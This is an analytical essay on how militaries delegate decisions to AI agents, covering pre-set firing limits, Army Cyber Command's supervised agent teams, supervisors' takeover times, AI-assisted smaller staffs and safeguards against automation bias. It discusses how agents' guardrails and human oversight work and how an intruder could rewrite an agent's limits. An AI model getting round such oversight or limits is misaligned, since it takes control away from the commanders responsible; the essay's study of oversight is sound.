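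An analyst can reconnect a server that routes emergency calls just as fast, but some callers will not get help in the meantime. If that harm also comes to 99 units, the threshold rises to 50%. An action is reversible only to the extent that people can undo its consequences. Somebody has to notice the mistake first, and mistakes are easy to miss when phishing reports are closed automatically. An attacker who knows the rule could also fake the symptoms on hundreds of laptops so that the defence shuts down the network, which is a good reason for the cap.

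In the missile case, if losing the ship is 49 times worse than shooting down a friendly jet, the formula favours firing at any contact with more than a 2% chance of being hostile. Of the contacts right at that threshold, 49 in 50 would be harmless. A navy that followed this rule could destroy many of its own aircraft, and a later review could not undo those losses. Patriot missile batteries did shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

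The solution is to have better information before the launch, so that few contacts are hard to identify. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is looking for AI that can help with this. In its request for proposals, the Pentagon acknowledges that closely spaced objects are hard to tell apart with existing tools. Flight corridors and working IFF also make contacts easier to identify, and a commander can check both before an attack.

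In offensive cyber operations, one word can cover both reversible and irreversible acts. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents on ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army programme for agents that find and "neutralize" targets on an adversary's systems. In answers to contractors, the Army said neutralising a threat could mean disabling it temporarily, disabling it completely or deleting it. A commander who authorised agents to neutralise threats without specifying how would have authorised all three.

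### How Army Cyber Command is loosening its limits

On 27 April 2026 the US Army asked executives from 14 technology companies how to handle an imagined crisis in 2027, in which an adversary's AI attacked military networks and kept adapting to the defences. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command, said "It's not just about augmenting the human", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that he came away wanting a "risk acceptance continuum" for deciding what to delegate, under which agents might get more freedom in a conflict than in peacetime.

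Practice has been more cautious. In August, Eubank said that staff discussed the agents' guardrails every day and that people still held responsibility for all risk (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, 2026). By October the command had planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. Each agent has the same work role as a human specialist. It trains in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and people oversee and retrain it before it works on the Army's network. Eubank told DefenseScoop that the guardrails came from what human operators had learned over the years and that the command planned to "incrementally reduce" them. He also said that no agent had yet strayed.

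*US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank said that, for the time being, all work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" and every team of agents checked in with its human team daily. Eubank also said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytic support officer six months. At that rate, a daily check-in covers about three months of an officer's work. Unless the agents hold every consequential action until the check-in, this is closer to human-on-the-loop supervision than "human-in-the-loop" implies.

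The board's hardest question is how much good behaviour is enough. If an agent handles *n* supervised cases without a serious error, then by a standard statistical rule we can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred such cases therefore support a claim that the rate is below 1%, while a claim that it is below one in 10,000 would need about 30,000. These results apply only to cases like those in the sample.

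It also applies only to the task in question. Nichols, who runs dozens of agents on home computers as a hobby, cites tests by the evaluation group METR in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols concludes that commanders should qualify agents task by task, much as the command's board does.

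The agents need protection as well as supervision. In a request for cyber defence agents, the Army required a complete, automatic record of every action, DefenseScoop reported, and an Army official warned that vulnerable agents would give adversaries a new target. An intruder who can rewrite an agent's limits can remove the protection that the board's decisions were meant to provide.

### When events don't fit the limits

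People usually write limits in calm conditions and may not imagine the cases that matter most. For example, a drone swarm may arrive to find that the tank formation it was sent to attack has scattered. Every drone can still be inside the approved area and period, but the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. A rule could require the swarm to return the case to a person when the formation breaks up, but someone has to think of that rule beforehand, and the software has to recognise the breakup.

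Adding rules helps only up to a point. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,048,576 ways, far too many for a staff to think through one by one. Lacey's tens of thousands of pages would contain many more conditions, and some would conflict. Simulations can search for bad combinations, but they contain only what a person or program has put into them. The directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if its revision of the directive compressed such testing.

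Army Cyber Command's idea of giving agents more freedom in wartime makes this problem worse, because deception and unfamiliar attacks are most likely in a war. The idea is still defensible, because slow defence also does the most harm then. A careful organisation would write its wartime limits in peacetime, test them against a team playing the attacker, and decide in advance who can switch to them and when they lapse. Otherwise someone will loosen the peacetime limits during an attack, with no time to test the new ones.

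### Taking over within seconds

Human-on-the-loop supervision assumes that a person can step in when the limits fail, even if they have watched for hours while nothing went wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The poorer recovery from failures in the 1999 experiment on levels of automation is consistent with this.

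The best measurements of how long a takeover lasts come from research on automated cars. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched traffic videos lasting between 1 and 20 seconds and then tried to reconstruct the scene. Their memory of where the other cars were improved with video length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

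After taking the controls from an automated system, a person still needs time to regain control. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let drivers in a simulator take over without urgency, some needed about 2 seconds and others about 26. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Watch officers have more training than these volunteers, but they also have more to understand than a driver on a motorway. If a destroyer captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide, a supervisor who hasn't been following the situation could spend all of that time working out where everything is.

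Several measures could better prepare supervisors to take over from an automated system. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, practise in a simulator. This would also preserve some of the skill that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear commanders will lose. Predictable handovers help too. In the study by Merat and colleagues, drivers' attention and steering were steadier when the automation switched off at fixed intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road. A system can therefore warn the supervisor as it approaches a limit, and show what has changed, what it is about to do and what will happen if nobody responds.

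None of this gives people more time to respond to an incoming missile. When a person can't realistically take over before the deadline, the designer has to assume that nobody will, and choose a default that the organisation can accept. The supervisor can still decide, before any contact appears, whether automatic fire should be on at all. For example, if a ship's own jets are due back, the supervisor could switch it off an hour beforehand in the sector they will fly through.

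## The view that smaller staffs should work with AI agents

A third group of reformers wants to replace large headquarters staffs with a few experienced officers who direct AI agents. Case-by-case approval and pre-set limits both leave the headquarters unchanged, but these reformers think it causes much of the delay. They argue that the staff spends most of the available time passing drafts between offices before a commander approves anything or sets a limit. They expect the largest gains in planning, where decisions take days.

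### How a decision passes through a headquarters

American and NATO headquarters divide their work among numbered sections. Section 1 handles personnel, 2 intelligence, 3 current operations, 4 logistics, 5 future plans, and 6 communications and cyber. Large headquarters add sections for training, budgets, and work with civilian agencies and foreign partners. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces this arrangement to reforms of the French revolutionary period, which Napoleon used and nineteenth-century Prussia refined.

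Suppose a division commander is deciding whether to cross a river tomorrow night. The intelligence section estimates what the enemy on the far bank will do. Planners draft two or three courses of action from that estimate, and the logistics section checks them against the bridges, fuel and ammunition available. If there are too few bridges, the planners revise the draft. The chief of staff settles disagreements, the sections turn their work into slides, and the commander hears a briefing and chooses a course of action. The operations section then writes the order, and each brigade begins its own version of the process.

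At each handover the draft waits until the next section is free. That section then has to reconstruct reasoning that the previous one condensed into a page or a slide. Speeding up one part of the headquarters can move the delay elsewhere. Jensen and Strohmeyer cite a division whose main command post worked so fast that the logistics and protection staff in outlying posts often fell behind. The need for coordination also grows faster than the staff. Four sections form six pairs that may need to agree, and nine form 36. In The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), Jensen calls the habit of adding people to solve ever more complex problems the "Napoleonic staff trap".

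An example with invented figures shows why these reformers want more than an AI tool for each section. A plan needs two hours of work from each of five sections and waits four hours before each one starts, so it takes 30 hours, including 20 hours of waiting. AI that does the work ten times as fast cuts the total to 21 hours. Merging the five steps into two, with the same ten hours of work and no AI, cuts it to 18. Doing both cuts it to nine. The results would be very different where drafts rarely wait, so a headquarters should time its own handovers before it reorganises.

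Matei and Reed (2025) propose a milder remedy in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*. AI would summarise field reports as they move up the chain of command and guidance as it moves down. This would speed up communication between layers without removing any of them.

### Three designs for a smaller staff

Jensen and Strohmeyer go further and describe three new staffs, each based on the work of a different sociologist.

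The Networked staff keeps the familiar functions but shrinks each section to a small team with its own AI agent. The intelligence team and its agent work out what the enemy might do. Their result goes straight to the agent for artillery and missiles, which picks areas to watch for targets, checks them against the stock of munitions and drafts the firing tasks. People in every function review what the agents produce before it reaches the commander, which slows the process somewhat.

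In the Relational staff, software takes over the work of the sections. Several clusters of agents, each covering all the functions, plan in parallel and finish whole planning cycles within seconds. A commander might tell one cluster to defend an area by using the terrain to channel the attackers, and another to strike first and disrupt the attack. The commander, or a handful of officers whom Jensen and Strohmeyer call "switchers", then chooses between complete plans. One cluster can also look for weaknesses in another's plan. This design needs the fewest people, but their work is the most demanding.

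The Adaptive staff is organised around the steps of a decision instead of by function. A small staff and a planning agent draft a plan, such as a defence along a ridge and a river. Operations agents keep revising the draft as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change, and the staff steers the revisions. This structure has two feedback loops, one between people and agents and one among the agents.

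| Design | What people do | What agents do | Where it is most likely to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Small teams review the work in each function | One agent per function, exchanging data directly | The links between functions |
| Relational | One or a few officers compare complete plans | Several clusters plan in parallel | The officers' knowledge, attention and survival |
| Adaptive | A small staff steers planning as events unfold | Planning and operations agents revise each other's work | The feedback, if it arrives late or an enemy falsifies it |

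### What the CSIS comparison measured

To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer built a library of more than 200 texts on the three sociologists, staff history, American doctrine and Chinese doctrine. They had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini assess each design against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a wave of precision strikes and an amphibious landing. Each design received 90 scores. Groups of about ten officers, all with more than ten years' experience, discussed what the models had written in three workshops in winter 2024.

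| Mean score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Precision strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Adaptive staff came first overall, but its overall score doesn't match the average of its three scenario scores. That average is 4.23, which would cut its lead over the Relational staff from 0.49 points to 0.33. If the error is in the landing score, the correct score would be 4.70, and the Adaptive staff would also have won that scenario.

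A bigger problem is that the scores come from three language models that read descriptions of the staff designs and rated them. No headquarters using any of these designs did any planning. A statistically significant difference between 90 such ratings shows only that the models consistently rated one description higher. The scores also leave out the existing staff, so they can't support the study's claim that smaller staffs produced viable options faster than "larger legacy organizations". Air Force planning experiments have tested AI tools, not rival staff designs. Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results illustrative and want several years of wargames in which competing staffs face the same scenarios.

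Jensen and Strohmeyer also have interests in the outcome. They acknowledge support from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the study's summary page. Strohmeyer directs agentic warfare at Scale AI, whose Donovan platform the study used.

The study is more useful as a list of weaknesses. It concedes, for example, that the first days of a blockade may call for restraint like that of Soviet submarine commanders in the Cuban Missile Crisis. A switcher reading the political signals could supply that restraint, while the higher-scoring Adaptive staff might miss those signals.

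### Two exercises at the Army War College

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article in Military Strategy Magazine, describes a wargame in which officers used AI for planning. Students on a course for theatre army staff played the game, which was set in the Pacific, on 18 July 2025. One team had Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the start because of problems in earlier exercises, but the players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players discovered this thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team adjusted late and nearly lost.

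In the other exercise, on 1 July, new Army strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it, and the AI system didn't bring it up. The lead facilitator noticed the gap because they had seen earlier classes' proposals change once Taiwan faded from the news.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that agents do not yet justify a major reorganisation of staffs. They call their evidence anecdotal, and it is weaker than their conclusion needs. They report no results for a team without AI, and agents did not run part of a staff in either exercise. People asked a chat system for advice, so the exercises show how a conventional planning group can misuse an AI adviser.

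They also argue that generative AI is by design incapable of the reasoning needed in unprecedented situations. One omission by a model that was already more than a year old can't establish that, particularly as the students made the same omission. Newer models have since been tested at the same college. For *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) had three faculty panels give ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral examination that senior officers take at the end of their course. All four passed without seeing the core curriculum. Boyce and Nagl discussed how the models' answers had degraded under pressure in the college's online journal, War Room (2026). However, the examination tests knowledge and argument, and a model that passes can still draft a plan that relies on ships that aren't there.

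Anyone designing a smaller staff can learn from the flawed Pacific plan. A logistics section exists largely to catch the kind of mistake that plan contained. A second agent that compares every plan with the available stocks could catch it sooner, if someone has included that check.

### Twenty soldiers and two thousand

The best-known evidence that a small staff can do the work of a large one comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System. Maven is the US military's software, built by Palantir, for combining sensor data and planning strikes. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET policy brief (Probasco, 2024), reports that with Maven the corps performed as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting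 cell, while the cell in Iraq "benefitted from" more than 2,000.

Probasco's team held anonymous interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The brief gives no source for the two headcounts and doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else. It also gives no figure for how many targets either cell got wrong. The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work, because one is the number of people in a cell and the other may include people who supported a cell from elsewhere.

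The corps also proved its methods in exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, while the cell in Iraq fought a war against enemies who returned fire and had civilians living among them. At least 21 companies helped build the corps's software, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises and went with them on deployments. Contractors were therefore doing some of the work once done at headquarters, but a count of the targeting cell does not include them.

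The claim may still be true. Before Maven, the corps's fire-support staff had no easy access to satellite images, and they requested permission and matched weapons to targets by hand. Software can remove much of this work. But the 100-to-1 ratio applies at most to that work, and it doesn't measure how well 20 people judge what the software finds. Army leaders hoped the system would let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people divided those decisions among themselves, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's attention.

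Later developments concern Maven's spread more than the ratio. CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon moved in 2026 to make Maven a programme of record, with a settled place in the budget, and to extend its role across the combatant commands. This is good evidence that commanders want the system. A proper test of the ratio would give a large staff and a small one the same targets, count everyone who contributes, and score mistakes as well as speed.

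### What a smaller staff gives up

A smaller staff has fewer people who might notice a mistake in a plan. If each person has a 5% chance of noticing a given mistake, independently of the others, the probability that at least one notices is 79% among 30 people and 23% among five. Each of the five would have to be about five times as likely to notice it to make up the difference. The real gap is probably smaller, because people in large staffs share assumptions. Everyone on the Gettysburg's watch team, for example, believed that the IFF was working. Reformers can also argue that five experienced officers will read a plan more closely than 30 busy ones, and that agents can check every line. But which posts are cut matters as much as how many, because cuts can fall on the people whose job is to object, as they have on the US military's civilian-protection staff.

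A small staff also has few people to spare. Twenty people who cover the day in two twelve-hour shifts have ten on duty, and a second crisis or a few casualties can occupy or remove half of them. The staff can add agents within minutes to handle a surge, but it can't add officers to judge their work that quickly. Jensen and Strohmeyer recognise a version of this problem in the Relational staff. Its switchers would be few and hard to replace, and China might try to blackmail or assassinate them before a war began.

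Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear a loss of practice, which would start with junior officers, who learn to judge plans by writing bad ones and having a superior criticise them. Jensen and Strohmeyer accept that agents put at risk what a staff learns from "the painful planning process", yet all their designs depend on more skilled officers than today's. If a headquarters cuts its junior posts from 30 to six and still needs three experienced planners from each cohort, it has to promote half its juniors instead of a tenth, and those juniors will have done less planning.

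The reply is to teach planning deliberately rather than rely on routine work to teach it. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers to study historical campaigns alongside data science and to fight repeated wargames against agents, in which a student could lose ten battles in a week. The Army's staff college has begun something similar. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, describes students meeting in November 2025 to check an AI system's account of how an enemy would react to their plan. For daily work, Wilcox and Metcalf propose that planners think about a problem before consulting AI, and stop using it whenever they no longer understand their own plan. Both the training and this rule take up some of the time that the agents save.

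Agents built on one model may also make the same mistakes. If each of three planning clusters independently overlooked a problem 5% of the time, all three would overlook it once in 8,000 cases. If they always overlooked it in the same cases, that would rise to once in 20. Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest varying the clusters' settings and giving them different reference works, which produces different plans but leaves the underlying model unchanged. Models from different companies offer more protection, but how much is hard to know because they were trained on much of the same public text. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all preferred the Adaptive staff, they may have been right, or they may have had a shared bias towards the word "adaptive". A person who works from other sources is still a useful check, as the facilitator in the Taiwan exercise was.

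All three designs rely on communications links and data systems. Chinese doctrine, as Jensen and Strohmeyer describe it, aims to jam an opponent's links and feed false data into its systems. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend duplicate communications, computers that can run the agents at the front without a distant data centre, and exercises with degraded links. Nichols proposes that units run models they control themselves and build trust in agents by watching how they perform when cut off from command. Local models can run without a connection to a distant server, but an agent that can no longer receive reports will go on planning from old ones.

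Large headquarters also depend on networks, and their clusters of tents and antennas are easy targets for missiles. But if the networks fail, 30 officers can still divide the work among themselves using maps and telephones. A unit could test how small its staff can be by switching the agents off without warning during an exercise and seeing whether the remaining officers can keep the force supplied and coordinated until the agents return. If they can't, the headquarters has cut too many officers, however well it performs on other days.

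### What the Air Force says agents require

The US Air Force is preparing to rely on AI agents. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, September 2026) reported that its leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with them. For a smaller staff, doctrine would have to settle which decisions an officer may leave to an agent and who takes over if it fails. Permissions would set what the agent can open, change or send. For example, an agent that may read fuel stocks can help write a plan, but it could also carry out part of that plan if it were allowed to reassign tankers.

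Speakers at the Air Force's main annual conference the same month discussed how far permissions should go. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons maker Epirus, described a progression for drone defence in which people begin in the loop, and eventually start the process and then stand outside it. Hiatt argued that operators with seconds to react worry less about the cost of a shot than about running out of interceptors, so they have to trust the weapon that saves them. Epirus sells such weapons, and operators learn to trust them by seeing drones fall. Commanders get no such quick proof from a planning agent, because they may not learn for weeks, if ever, that another plan would have been better.

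Training has advanced furthest. In May 2026 the Air Force announced a programme to teach every airman the basics of AI, according to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026). Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, reported that a RAND report proposed going further, with certificates that specialists could accumulate over a career, and recommended that the service treat AI skills as part of its readiness for war. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* emphasises retaining people with these skills. Losing one person would hurt a staff of 20 far more than a staff of 200.

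In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, suggested starting with narrow tasks. Operators still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results of those tasks should look like, so they can second-guess the system. Before removing a section, a headquarters could similarly ask whether anyone who remains has done that section's work often enough to recognise a wrong answer.

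## The view that roles should be separated and some steps kept slow

Merging the steps of a decision reduces waiting but removes points at which a second person would have looked at the case afresh. A fourth group of reformers wants to keep some of those points and deliberately slow them down. The fullest case for this is in *The Triage Trap* by Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command. Talbert argues that the gravest failure comes before the approval step. Software searches the images, ranks what it finds and highlights one building. The commander, whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, can accept or refuse that building but never learns that there were others.

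### A discounted option and a missing one

In this "triage trap", options that contradict the system aren't on the screen. Talbert distinguishes it from automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives but give them too little weight. For example, the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 trusted the system's classification even though they had human observations that contradicted it.

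Suppose a strike cell is looking for a missile launcher hidden in a village. The software scores a workshop at 85% and a barn at 15%. The launcher is in the barn, and a patrol has reported fresh tyre tracks nearby. If the screen shows both buildings and the officer picks the workshop because of its score, the officer has weighed the evidence badly. Training can help, and so can telling the officer how often an 85% score is right. If the screen shows only the workshop, the same training might at best lead the officer to refuse the strike, which would spare the people in the workshop but leave the launcher able to fire. To find the launcher, the cell needs a different remedy, such as requiring the software to display every candidate it scores above 10%.

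The officer can still ignore the barn once it is on the screen, so the cell needs both remedies. Warning people about AI errors, the usual remedy for automation bias, is also imperfect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings reduced people's mistakes in two of the three experiments, but in the third, people who had received a general warning still followed wrong suggestions while the AI was assisting them.

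Talbert's first-hand evidence for the triage trap comes from a training exercise. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost a role-player who slipped out of a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system moved that camera's feed below more confident matches. When another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. One anecdote can't establish how often good options disappear this way. The analyst could recover this one because the unranked footage was still available and there was time to watch it.

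Annett and Giordano see much the same problem, but they want the commander to exercise judgement before the operation instead of during it. Talbert wants to protect the commander's judgement during the operation, with several safeguards that need extra time or staff.

### One person finds, another authorises

Where there are enough people, Talbert would have one person find the target and another authorise the strike. The second person can judge the strike more independently because they have not spent an hour building the case for it. US forces already work roughly like this when they strike targets that appear at short notice. Talbert suggests that small units could use a brief pause or a secondary check instead.

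At 1,000 cases a day, an organisation whose authorisers spend ten minutes on each case needs about 29 more people.

The gain from adding a second person depends on how independent that person is, and real pairs often achieve less than two independent people would. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two aviation studies in which crews of two detected no more autopilot failures than one person did. In Cymek's own experiments, volunteers searched images for rare targets, as radiologists do in breast screening. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching. They still found as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone.

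The drop in false alarms is encouraging for strikes, where a false alarm can kill bystanders. But Cymek's inspectors both did the same job, whereas an authoriser judges a case someone else has assembled. No published experiment seems to compare strike cells with and without separate roles for assembling and authorising.

### Judging before the answer appears

Talbert's next safeguard is to show the AI's recommendation but hide its confidence until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. A stricter version, like the provisional opinion in case-by-case approval, also hides the recommendation until then. A team can apply the same safeguard between people by having the authoriser record a view before learning what the finder thinks.

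The FBI adopted a rule of this kind after a wrongful arrest. In May 2004 it arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer from Portland, Oregon, over the Madrid train bombings and held him for two weeks (Ryan, 2006, *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*). Examiners had used a computer search to help match him to a fingerprint from the case. A powerful search of such a large database can turn up a confusingly similar print from the wrong person, according to a summary by Forensic Resources. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) recorded an international panel's finding that two later examinations were "tainted" because the examiners knew the first examiner's conclusion. The inspector general recommended that examiners document the features of a crime-scene print before comparing it with a suspect's, and that the laboratory change how it does blind verification. By 2011 the laboratory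 required examiners to finish and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at any known print.

Experiments support the stricter version. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios, six with good AI advice and six with misleading advice. One group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing the advice, and another saw the advice first. When the advice was misleading, the group that judged first had about 1.9 times the odds of a fully correct answer and 60% lower odds of copying the bad advice completely. When the advice was good, that group's odds of a correct answer were 18% lower. This difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 13% higher, so judging first may lead to fewer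 correct answers when the advice is good. These results don't show how the order affects people who are short of time.

Hiding only the confidence score has much less support. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled fingerprint search results before giving them to examiners. The order still steered the examiners' attention, although it no longer meant anything. A highlighted building could also steer attention, even with no score beside it. One fingerprint service is considering both hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, but *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* calls for more research on whether this would help.

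Judging first also doesn't avoid the triage trap if the reviewer judges only the highlighted building. To avoid it, the reviewer has to start with the village, which takes far longer. No staff can do this for thousands of contacts, though they could check a sample of those the software set aside.

### The effort of saying no

Talbert expects approval to become the default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one. Talbert therefore wants it to be as easy to challenge a recommendation as to accept it, with the underlying evidence readily available. This requires some design work but hardly any staff.

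*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such extra effort on 2,784 people who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. They let more wrong figures through but overturned fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). In a strike cell, those two kinds of mistake would not cancel out, because letting a wrong figure through corresponds to bombing the wrong building.

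Making an AI suggestion as easy to reject as to accept may not stop people from accepting flawed ones. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Of the students who could accept all eight at once, 32% did so. Of those who had to accept or reject each one separately, with equal effort either way, 31% accepted them all. The share fell to 16% in a third group, whose members also had to write a reason for each decision.

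That third condition resembles another of Talbert's safeguards. Before authorising a strike, the decider states in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If the decider can't, the authorisation pauses. In the experiment, writing reasons cut the acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41% without reducing the acceptance of sound ones. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about 120 seconds to 297, or 22 seconds more per decision. At 1,000 cases a day, that would add about six hours of work. A considered reason for a strike would probably take longer to write than a comment on an essay, but it would still add much less work than a second reviewer.

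The students had to justify both acceptances and rejections, whereas Talbert asks people to justify only approvals. If people avoid extra effort, as Beck and colleagues found, Talbert's rule should make them more likely to refuse. It might prevent more wrong strikes than the students' results suggest, but also more correct ones.

### Rival explanations and assigned dissent

The most direct safeguard against the triage trap is requiring the system to show competing hypotheses, other possible targets or explicit uncertainty. Talbert wants doctrine to say when this requirement applies, because later checks cannot restore an option the software has already dropped.

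Showing an officer alternative targets can improve or worsen accuracy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the right building is first on the software's list in 80% of cases and second or third in 14%. An officer who sees only the first building, and always strikes, hits the right one 80% of the time. An officer who sees three might pick correctly in 70% of the cases where the right building is second or third, which adds 9.8 percentage points. If the same officer wrongly abandons the first building in 5% of the cases where it is right, that subtracts 4 points, leaving overall accuracy at about 86%. If the officer abandons it in more than about 12% of those cases, showing the alternatives makes accuracy worse.

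In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI system playing devil's advocate made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also more likely to reject right advice. Software may also fill the second and third places with candidates so weak that nobody takes them seriously.

American intelligence agencies already require analysts to consider plausible alternatives. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, cite a RAND study in which reports using structured techniques to do this covered a wider range of outcomes. A wider range helps someone who might otherwise see only one option, but it doesn't mean the reports were more often right.

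An organisation can also give a person the job of disagreeing. Israeli military intelligence set up a Devil's Advocate unit after it failed to foresee the 1973 war. Hanauer and Connell report that by 2023 the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. Between 21 and 27 September that year, its head warned four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, twice in writing, once in a speech and once in a presentation to the head of military intelligence. Nobody acted on the warnings, and Hamas attacked on 7 October. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger unit would have persuaded leaders so sure of the opposite. A dissenting unit is also bound to be wrong often, since its job is to argue against whatever most people believe, and officials may have learned to discount it.

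Assigned dissenters can also be unconvincing. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people told to play devil's advocate struggled to argue for views they did not hold. The Cipher Brief concludes from the Israeli case that agencies should train all their analysts to test assumptions instead of relying on lone contrarians, and War on the Rocks makes a similar proposal for military planners. Small Wars Journal proposes giving dissenters more power by letting red teams, groups that play the adversary to find weaknesses, block the deployment of an AI targeting model. A strike cell could use a weaker version of this, in which its dissenter can hold a strike for five minutes or until a named officer answers the objection in writing. This would make the objection harder to ignore while limiting the delay.

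### When delay kills

These measures slow a force down, and its enemy may act faster. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that as long as a person has to decide, "the cycle runs at human speed", while adversaries are moving towards machine speed. Talbert partly agrees, accepting that some safeguards would have to give way in missile defence and against drone swarms, where survival depends on seconds. Talbert would keep the slow steps for decisions with irreversible consequences, above all deliberate or strategic strikes, and let other parts of the process run at machine speed.

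But some irreversible decisions have to be made within seconds, as with the Gettysburg's shot at a friendly jet. Under Talbert's exemption, such cases would depend on the limits the crew had set and the preparations they had made beforehand. Strikes on moving targets are harder cases because they are just as irreversible but allow minutes or hours for a decision.

Suppose a cell considers 100 such strikes, ten of them on the wrong target. The safeguards add three minutes to each strike and stop four of the ten wrong ones. If 2% of targets escape every minute, about five of the 90 real ones escape during the delay. As long as the reviewers refuse no real targets, the delay is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about 1.3 times as bad as losing a real target. Many commanders would accept that trade, because the cell may find an escaped target again the next day but can't undo the deaths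 of bystanders. If 10% escaped every minute, about 24 would escape, and a wrong strike would have to be more than about six times as bad to justify the delay. A cell could estimate the escape rate from its own records and choose which safeguards to keep for each type of target.

Slowness does not guarantee a good decision either. A US strike in Kabul in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the strike cell built up its assumptions over eight hours. That was plenty of time for somebody to argue for another explanation.

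### Safeguards that become rituals

Talbert warns that people under pressure will find ways around the safeguards or comply with them only superficially. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, some students gave reasons as weak as "it's reasonable", and some justified rejecting every flawed suggestion with "Not really necessary".

When decisions become routine, people can stop recording meaningful reasons for them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined how staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode computer warnings about medicines. In 37.7% of the overrides, staff selected no reason. They typed a reason 13,461 times, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". A strike cell that approved hundreds of targets a day could end up with a similar log.

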